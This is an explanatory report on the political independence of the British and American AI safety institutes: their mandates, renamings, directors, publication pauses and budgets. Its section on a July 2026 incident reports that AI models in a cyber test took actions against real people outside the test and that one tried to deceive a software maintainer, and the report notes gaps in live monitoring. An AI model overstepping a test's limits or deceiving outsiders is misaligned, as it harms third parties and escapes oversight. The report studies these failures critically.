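# How government AI safety institutes can keep their independence under political pressure

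## What AI safety institutes do and how politics can reach them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build those models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023, around an AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers launched that April with £100 million. The American one began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, with $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan set up a third in February 2024.

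*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three institutes together because they all have technical staff, sit inside government, focus narrowly on the safety of the most advanced models, and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office dates from the same period but also regulates the whole European AI market. Ten countries besides Britain now have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

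Both founding governments have since renamed their institutes. The British AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping its initials. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

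### What a test produces

The central activity of a safety institute is testing models before their developers release them, known as pre-deployment evaluation. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four methods: automated sets of questions, red-teaming by experts who try to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task compared with an internet search, and tests of models that act as agents, planning and using tools over many steps.

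The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good example of such work. The American company Anthropic had just announced Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", Mythos succeeded 73% of the time; a year earlier, no model could do any of them. AISI also tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

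An evaluation produces measurements with caveats. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would not declare any system "safe", set a pass mark for its tests, or "hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute gives feedback to the developer, advises the government, and publishes a selection of the results.

### Why companies cooperate, and what institutes cannot do

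AISI has no legal power to compel access to a model, and only legislation could give it one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Ministers created the institute by their own decision, and Parliament never legislated for it. Rost (2026) concludes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

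Araujo and colleagues argue that lacking regulatory powers spared the institutes much bureaucracy and political trouble. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, however, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but would not rule out a statutory one, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

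Anthropic's stated reason for cooperating, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), is that governments have deep expertise in national security, including some secret knowledge. Araujo and colleagues suspect that companies also cooperate because refusing may bring stricter enforcement on them. A third reason is probably that some companies would rather deal with one federal tester than with many state laws. OpenAI has asked the federal government to make CAISI the lead tester within a single national framework.

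None of these reasons is binding. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI did not regain access for 17 days. An institute can still test a model after launch, but by then it is too late for the developer to repair safeguards before anyone uses the model, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted.

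### Independence from whom, and in what

A body can be independent of one group but not another, or on only some matters. In 2024 Britain's AISI called itself "an independent evaluator" although it was part of a ministry. It meant that it was independent of the AI companies. When the government founded AISI, it promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but gave no similar assurance about ministers.

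Ministers and companies each hold something that an institute needs, in every part of its work:

| Matter | What ministers hold | What companies hold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | The mandate, which fixes the risks that count | The models: which version testers get, how early, with which safeguards removed |
| Findings | Early sight of drafts, where procedure allows it | Technical facts about the model that testers cannot check alone |
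| Publication | Secrecy on grounds of national security | Claims of commercial confidentiality |
| Staffing | Appointment of the director | Secondments, and the past and future jobs of technical staff |
| Money | The budget | Access, for which no budget is a substitute |

Formal independence is protection written into law or rules, such as fixed terms, a separate budget or a right to publish. Actual independence is how far a body reaches and reports its findings without outside direction in practice. A body can have either without the other. A director who hopes for reappointment may soften a sentence despite legal protection, and ministers may leave an unprotected body alone for years because it is useful to them or because they have not noticed it. AISI had almost no formal independence when it published its blunt report on Mythos, which came six days after Anthropic's announcement, according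 to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The report is only weak evidence of actual independence, since nobody in the British government had an evident reason to want a different result.

Credibility is a fact about the audience. An institute has it when outsiders believe that a finding would have been the same whatever the government or the companies wanted. An honest institute can lack credibility and a pliant one can enjoy it for a while. (Scholars of science advice also ask whether advice is relevant to the decision at hand, which they call salience, and whether the process behind it was fair, which they call legitimacy.)

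Two kinds of abuse depend on an institute's credibility. One is cover, which means using an expert body's authority to justify a decision that officeholders made on other grounds. Suppose a minister has privately promised a company that hospitals will buy its new model, and then asks the institute for a quick test of how well the model resists hacking. The test finds no weaknesses, and the minister tells parliament that the country's leading experts have cleared the model for hospitals.

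Scapegoating means blaming an expert body for something that is wholly or partly the fault of the people who made the decisions. Suppose the institute warns ministers in writing that a model can help amateurs break into water utilities, and the ministers do nothing. After an attack cuts off a city's water, the ministers announce an inquiry into why the institute failed to protect the public.

A minister can use an institute's findings to justify a decision, then blame the institute if the decision turns out badly. Political scientists call both tactics blame avoidance, meaning what officeholders do to escape or limit blame for bad outcomes. An institute with no say over model releases is easy to use in both ways because its findings carry authority but oblige nobody to act.

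### Six channels of pressure

Officeholders can influence an institute through its mandate, name, budget and place in government. They can also appoint and dismiss its people, control what it publishes and quote its work selectively. Outsiders can observe some of these kinds of influence far more easily than others.

A change of mandate is the most visible form of political pressure. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), officials asked the new body to help researchers "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The newer mission, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government, focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guard against burdensome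 foreign regulation of American technology. A danger that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as loss of control over a future system, fits badly under that wording. In Britain, the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. When the institute's name changed from "safety" to "security", Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to see them as a priority. Anyone can compare old and new mission statements, but the comparison cannot settle motive, because elected governments are entitled to choose priorities. It would be more suspicious if a risk dropped out of the mandate soon after an awkward finding about it.

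Outsiders can watch for political pressure through appointments by tracking how long a director's term runs, whether the government advertises the post, how long an interim appointment lasts, and whether a director leaves soon after an unwelcome report. AISI listed an interim director in mid-2026. Outsiders cannot see whether a director is being cautious in order to keep the job.

Public budget lines and staff numbers show how much money an institute has. The AI Security Institute reported £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2026, far more than its American counterpart's early $10 million. But the founding paper made that support "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the funds, so the government that provides the money also judges whether the institute still needs it. Observers can learn more from a cut to a single team than from the total budget.

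An institute's place in government determines how many officials stand between its testers and a minister, and whose instructions the testers must follow. AISI describes itself as working "in the heart of the UK government", and its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. That double role may well get findings heard, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell advice from policy. In the United States, NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with companies to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce. Outsiders can inspect organisation charts, double appointments and announcements like this one, but generally not the text of the agreements.

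Control of publication is harder to observe because the evidence is reports that never appear. AISI aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results. In October 2025, a British minister told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An outsider can compare that figure with the number of published reports, and can measure the time between a model's launch and the report on it. Neither check shows whether a result was withheld for security reasons or because it was inconvenient. Sometimes the evaluation criteria are also undisclosed. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had finished its framework for evaluating advanced models without releasing the document or the metrics.

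Politicians can quote an institute's findings selectively without having any power over the institute. Two news reports on the Mythos evaluation show how easy this is, though neither outlet had a political purpose. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the completed takeover and mentioned the missing defenders lower down. Quinn led with the missing defenders and wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether Mythos was the threat Anthropic described. Both reports are accurate, but a minister who wanted to restrict the model could quote the first, and one who wanted to leave it alone could quote the second. Selective quotation is the easiest abuse to catch if the full report is public, but nearly impossible to catch otherwise.

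### Why findings about AI risk bend easily

An institute can usually bend a finding without saying anything false, because the science leaves so many choices open. AISI wrote in 2024 that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and although the field has grown since, basic questions of method remain open. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. The Mythos scores were still climbing at the largest budget AISI tried, so an institute that wanted a reassuring number could stop the test early and describe exactly what it had done. Rost also stresses that a test can show that a capability is present but can never prove that it is absent. A careless or self-interested paraphrase can therefore turn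 an honest "We found no dangerous capability" into "the model is safe".

There is also no agreed threshold for when an AI capability becomes dangerous. Rost, citing a comparison of AI companies' safety policies, reports that the policies share no such threshold. Whether a government should worry about a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts on an undefended network is a matter of judgement, and whoever makes that judgement can present it as if it were the test result.

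In most sciences, a rival laboratory would correct this by repeating the work. A second food laboratory, for example, can buy the same eggs. But hardly anyone outside government and the company can obtain an unreleased AI model, especially in the form CAISI frequently receives, with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, a sensible precaution that makes the methods harder to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, so outsiders can check an institute's verdict on a Chinese open model such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in 2026, much more easily than its verdict on the most advanced closed models, most of which are American.

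### Four views on staying credible

Advocates of legal insulation want the law to guarantee fixed terms, a separate budget and a right to publish, so that ministers could interfere only by breaking or changing the law in public. Defenders of ministerial control hold that an institute does the most good when it is close to ministers who answer to voters, because that closeness brings it money, access and a hearing. Those who favour accountability to both science and politics would make the institute a boundary organization, which works between the two and must satisfy both scientists and officeholders. Proponents of several evaluators want other governments' institutes, universities and private testers to examine the same models, so that a distorted finding would stand out.

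## Pressure on the American institute, 2025 to 2026

Between June 2025 and November 2026, officials in Washington used most of the six channels of pressure on the American institute, and they seldom needed anyone's consent. No statute sets out the institute's duties, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, so officials can change them by instruction. A House bill would write the duties into law. Public documents record some of the officials' actions, but the only evidence for others is what unnamed officials told reporters.

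### A new name and a new mission

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change and saw it as the same core mission under a new name.

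For most of a year, events supported Carson's view. CAISI received seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, including national security evaluations and work on voluntary standards, according to CAISI's careers page. Smith (2026) reported that CAISI was still looking for AI experts in March 2026 as its work expanded.

But the institute's mandate had changed. In a presentation that same month, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI, at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two were deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. A body whose job includes spreading American models has a reason to go easy on them in its reports. According to Transformer, some lawmakers see a similar conflict in the Commerce Department itself, whose mission is economic growth, and have discussed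 moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State.

### Collin Burns and a missing web page

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Mitchell reported on 23 April that the Commerce Department had picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". According to a note under her story, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI. Transformer wrote that he was four days into his tenure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the government hired and then fired him within days. New employees often spend their first week on onboarding, so all three accounts may describe the same few days.

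The accounts differ more seriously on who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Neither account names an official who gave hostility to Anthropic as the motive.

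There was also a reasonable argument for replacing Burns, who would have been judging his recent employer and its rivals. The Commerce Department did not make that argument. In its statement, it praised the "scientific leadership" of Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

According to Transformer, in May the department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. The testing seems to have continued. At the end of September, CAISI's careers page still described leading companies as voluntary partners in testing their models before release.

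### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order meant to speed up cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to a letter to the White House from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), Trump told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. He let the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Trump did not name CAISI among those responsible for building the process, although it had been doing this kind of measurement since its founding.

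A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, named one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works from the White House. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing.

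The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills helps attackers choose a model, and a report on weak safeguards helps them get past those safeguards. If the government's main measurements were going to be secret, a civilian unit that published similar ones would also have undercut the new arrangement. But CAISI could have withheld the sensitive details and published the rest, as AISI does with its methods. AISI had also published its own scores for Mythos in April, so some of the information was already public.

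The public learned of Cairncross's instruction from a newspaper. An override clause would have forced him to put it in a published order.

Budd wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His office published the text four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd accepted much of the security case, calling the NSA's expertise critical and asking that CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly from competition, writing that open findings help American researchers and companies and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. This argument is stronger for reports on Chinese models than for reports on American ones, although his request covered both.

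### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally imposed the restrictions as export controls.

Yet CAISI played only a minor part in it, Transformer reported. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests days before the model went offline. The outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listened to, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and David Sacks, Trump's former AI coordinator. Several business leaders also took part, as did Lutnick, though apparently with less influence.

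Politico, which Transformer cites, gave a different list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded. It included Bessent and Lutnick as well as Cairncross, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls. Fall is on neither list. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms closer to what Sacks wanted. CAISI had an equally small role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

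Reporters reconstructed both lists, and the lists differ, which is a reason not to rely on any single name. But neither list includes the head of the government's testing body.

Officials seem to have decided on the restrictions without CAISI. In these accounts nobody altered its results, and Transformer mentions no one who cited its tests to justify the restrictions. An advisory institute has no right to have its advice followed, but being ignored is a problem when its only power is that people listen to it. Companies had also begun to credit others. The system cards (safety reports that developers issue with their models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported its findings privately.

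### What the institute went on publishing

CAISI could still publish some work after the June instruction. On 17 July it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and roughly as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It also warned that the model's safeguards let it help users develop cyber exploits.

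Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. On the simulated corporate network that AISI had used for Mythos, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST's list of the institute's publications, which runs to December 2026, also includes an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task is open for comment until February 2027. The claim in ABC News that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

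The list contains no recent report devoted to an American model, but that was already true before June. The last one, from late 2024, is a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, and the model evaluations between then and the June order were of Chinese models. So outsiders can barely tell what the order changed. It may have stopped reports on American models that CAISI was preparing, or officials may have relaxed the order for foreign models.

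If officials did make an exception for Chinese models, the security reason only partly explains it. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a public warning that its safeguards allow exploit development is at least as useful to an attacker as the same warning about a closed model. A better defence of the exception is that CAISI tests American models with their safeguards switched off and depends on the companies' trust. But the Kimi report included average scores for leading American models tested that way, so officials evidently did not consider all such numbers dangerous. Whatever the reason, an institute that reports only on a rival country's models can give readers a lopsided picture even if everything it reports is accurate.

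### Fall's resignation and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned in July after three months as director, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The department gave no public reason (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

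Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to ABC News. Because Raman also runs NIST, the institute has no one whose main job is to speak up for it.

Other parts of the government were meanwhile taking on related work. The White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to identify security flaws, coordinate reviews and manage access to some advanced models, and Morris noted that CAISI was not on the list of participating agencies. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Transformer had written in July that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but outsiders cannot check what that role is until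 the framework is released.

According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The story does not name any members or committee or mention an answer, so it is much weaker evidence of resistance than Budd's letter.

### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day the institute's careers page used the name CAISSI. This second renaming is weak evidence of pressure on the institute because the order applied across the government, though the new name does put innovation ahead of standards.

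The reorganisation that followed matters more. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

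A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier, which would be April, the month the administration dropped Burns. If the official was right, Cairncross was already co-managing CAISI at Lutnick's invitation when he told it to stop publishing. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which fits this account.

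The White House attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An official told The Information that these problems showed the need to bring the institute's leadership closer to the White House's AI decisions. The events of June make this explanation plausible, since the people who tested the models had no part in the decisions about them.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had more control over the institute than its organisation chart suggests. CAISSI formally reports directly to the director of NIST, but two former government officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. This may be the same arrangement that The Information described, or a step towards it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, while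 others argued that closeness to the White House could bring the institute prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

### Money and staff

Published figures for the institute's budget differ because reporters count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. ABC News says the American budget is about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, and Transformer says AISI's budget is almost six times the American one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which is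 consistent with the £66 million that AISI reports.

The institute's regular appropriation is no larger than the $10 million it started with, although its work has grown. There is little sign that the administration used money to punish the institute. Congress sets the appropriation, and a House spending ceiling of $20 million blocked an attempt in June to authorise more.

Staffing is more worrying. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, although CAISI's technical talent, which includes Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment work at OpenAI, is widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. ABC News mentions departures without giving a number. By 30 September, six months after CAISI's call for experts, all six of its teams were "not hiring at this time". The cause could be political trouble, a shortage of money or the end of the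 federal financial year, which fell that day.

### The channels and the evidence

| Channel | Events | Evidence | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and name | New mission, June 2025; classified cyber testing given to other agencies, June 2026; second renaming, September 2026 | Public documents | Less regulation; stronger cyber defence |
| Appointments | Fall replaces Burns, April 2026; Fall resigns, July; no permanent director in November | On the record, except who removed Burns and why | A "different direction"; Fall was always temporary |
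| Money | Flat appropriation; no hiring in September | Press reports and the institute's own page | None |
| Place in government | Co-management from April; planned move of three officials; informal reporting to the White House | Unnamed officials | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |
| Publication | Web page removed, May; reports paused, June; testing framework unreleased since August | Unnamed officials for the pause; press reports for the others | National security, for the pause |
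| Selective quotation | None reported | None | None |

The treatment of CAISI over Mythos and Fable fits none of these channels, because officials can ignore an institute without touching it.

The events that matter most for independence, the pause in publication and the move towards the White House, are also the ones that rest on unnamed sources. The pause very likely happened. A spokeswoman did not deny it when she had the chance, and a senator from the president's own party took it seriously enough to write to the men responsible. The four sources on the move gave compatible accounts despite their different positions. A White House official was defending the plan, a Commerce official was describing how it began, and the other two had left the government.

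The evidence on motive is much weaker, and no one in these accounts identifies a particular finding that officials changed or suppressed. Fear may be part of the explanation, since the two former officials withheld their names to protect staff who still work there.

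## The British institute's move to the centre of government

Britain's AISI has also moved closer to its head of government, but it did so openly, and ministers mostly praise it. This makes the British record harder to interpret than the American one. Too much government favour can make outsiders lose faith in an institute, but it leaves less evidence than a dismissal or an order to stop publishing.

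### From safety to security

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government argued at the time that the public needed "publicly accountable evaluations" because developers' own safety research followed no common standard.

Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024. In February 2025 the Labour government changed "safety" to "security" in the institute's name. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The institute's founding paper had covered bias and discrimination, so "always"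 was wrong. Kyle said his department would handle those problems through other programmes.

The institute gained some work in return. Kyle announced a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He also kept within the institute's remit the risk of harm from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them. The American institute's later focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves much less room for that risk.

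Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute regretted the loss of the work on bias. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that "under the banner of security" the government might scrutinise military AI systems superficially and pass them before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry, and her concern has some support in Kyle's statement that the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading AI companies. Neither critic pointed to an awkward finding about bias that might have prompted the change, so a shift in ministers' priorities remains the simplest explanation.

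### The bill that would have moved AISI away from ministers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. DSIT began drafting a bill. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cites press reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI safety institute into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The campaign group ControlAI says the government also promised the safety institute statutory status in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy that ministers had commissioned from the investor Matt Clifford.

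Parliament has passed no such law. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. Ministers have left the question open. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" but did not name a bill (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

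There is a reasonable argument against compulsory testing. The committee observed that American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, outside Britain's legal reach, and that a British law might lead them to release later in Britain or not at all. This argument does not apply to the other half of the bill, because Britain can make the institute a separate legal body whatever American companies think. Ministers had put both measures in the same bill, so the institute got neither when the bill stalled.

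### Into the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026). By early September MPs were addressing Narayan at two departments, the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DSIT no longer existed; its science work had passed to the new department, and AISI had become part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (AISI's *AI Security Institute*). At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT.

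Burnham could move the institute quickly because no statute specified where it belonged. The move probably gave it more influence. Narayan now attends Cabinet, and AISI's directors can write directly to the prime minister, as they did in November. The centre of government may also be a better place for dealing with Washington. When the White House asked American companies to withhold models from AISI in September, the matter reached the House of Commons within days. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. A science ministry would have struggled to settle such a dispute alone. But every such dispute gives the prime minister a diplomatic reason to care about what AISI publishes. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security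 Institute*, called AISI's path "delicate" as demands for regulation grew.

On 23 September the government announced that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (not the 2023 taskforce from which AISI grew). According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she was giving up her two full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would also take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

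The change only partly separated testing from advice. Nobody now runs AISI's technical work while also advising the prime minister, but Leung still holds one post at the institute and another in government AI policy. The announcement described her future work only as strategic advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether a vice-chair can influence what AISI publishes.

Ties to companies also worried MPs that month. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Unlike AISI, ARIA has its own Act of Parliament, but the Act did not prevent Clifford from holding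 both roles.

### The security incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, days after Burnham took office, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI models in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, and the institute published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August.

The exercise compared an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project, who refused to go along with it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that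 this had depended on human vigilance.

AISI admitted a good deal about its own part:

- It had deliberately given the models open access to the internet, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It called both common practice in such tests.
- It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".
- Faulty instructions in a number of runs led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.
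- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert.
- Testers had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

AISI also defended itself, describing the behaviour as "precisely the kind" that it exists to uncover and stressing that its own procedures had found it. This is a generous account, because the testers had set out to measure hacking skill, and general security monitoring detected the other behaviour through a data transfer. AISI also called the setting "a controlled evaluation", although the models had reached people who had no part in it.

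Still, AISI published a list of its own mistakes a week after making them, which few organisations do. It promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and said it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though the two had not yet agreed its scope. That review matters because AISI was otherwise the only judge of its own conduct.

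### Whether anyone became a scapegoat

AISI itself made the decisions that mattered in July. No minister is known to have chosen the internet settings, so ministers who criticised AISI for them would have been holding it to account rather than scapegoating it.

Ministers could still have exaggerated AISI's fault or used the incident as a reason to take work away from it, and a new government that had inherited the institute might have been tempted to. AISI's account was the first on record, because it had told the public nearly five weeks before Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 7 September. A month later, Narayan called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state". Burnham told MPs in November that it was "a global asset" and credited Sunak with setting it up. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments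 had damaged public trust, but called AISI's work "invaluable".

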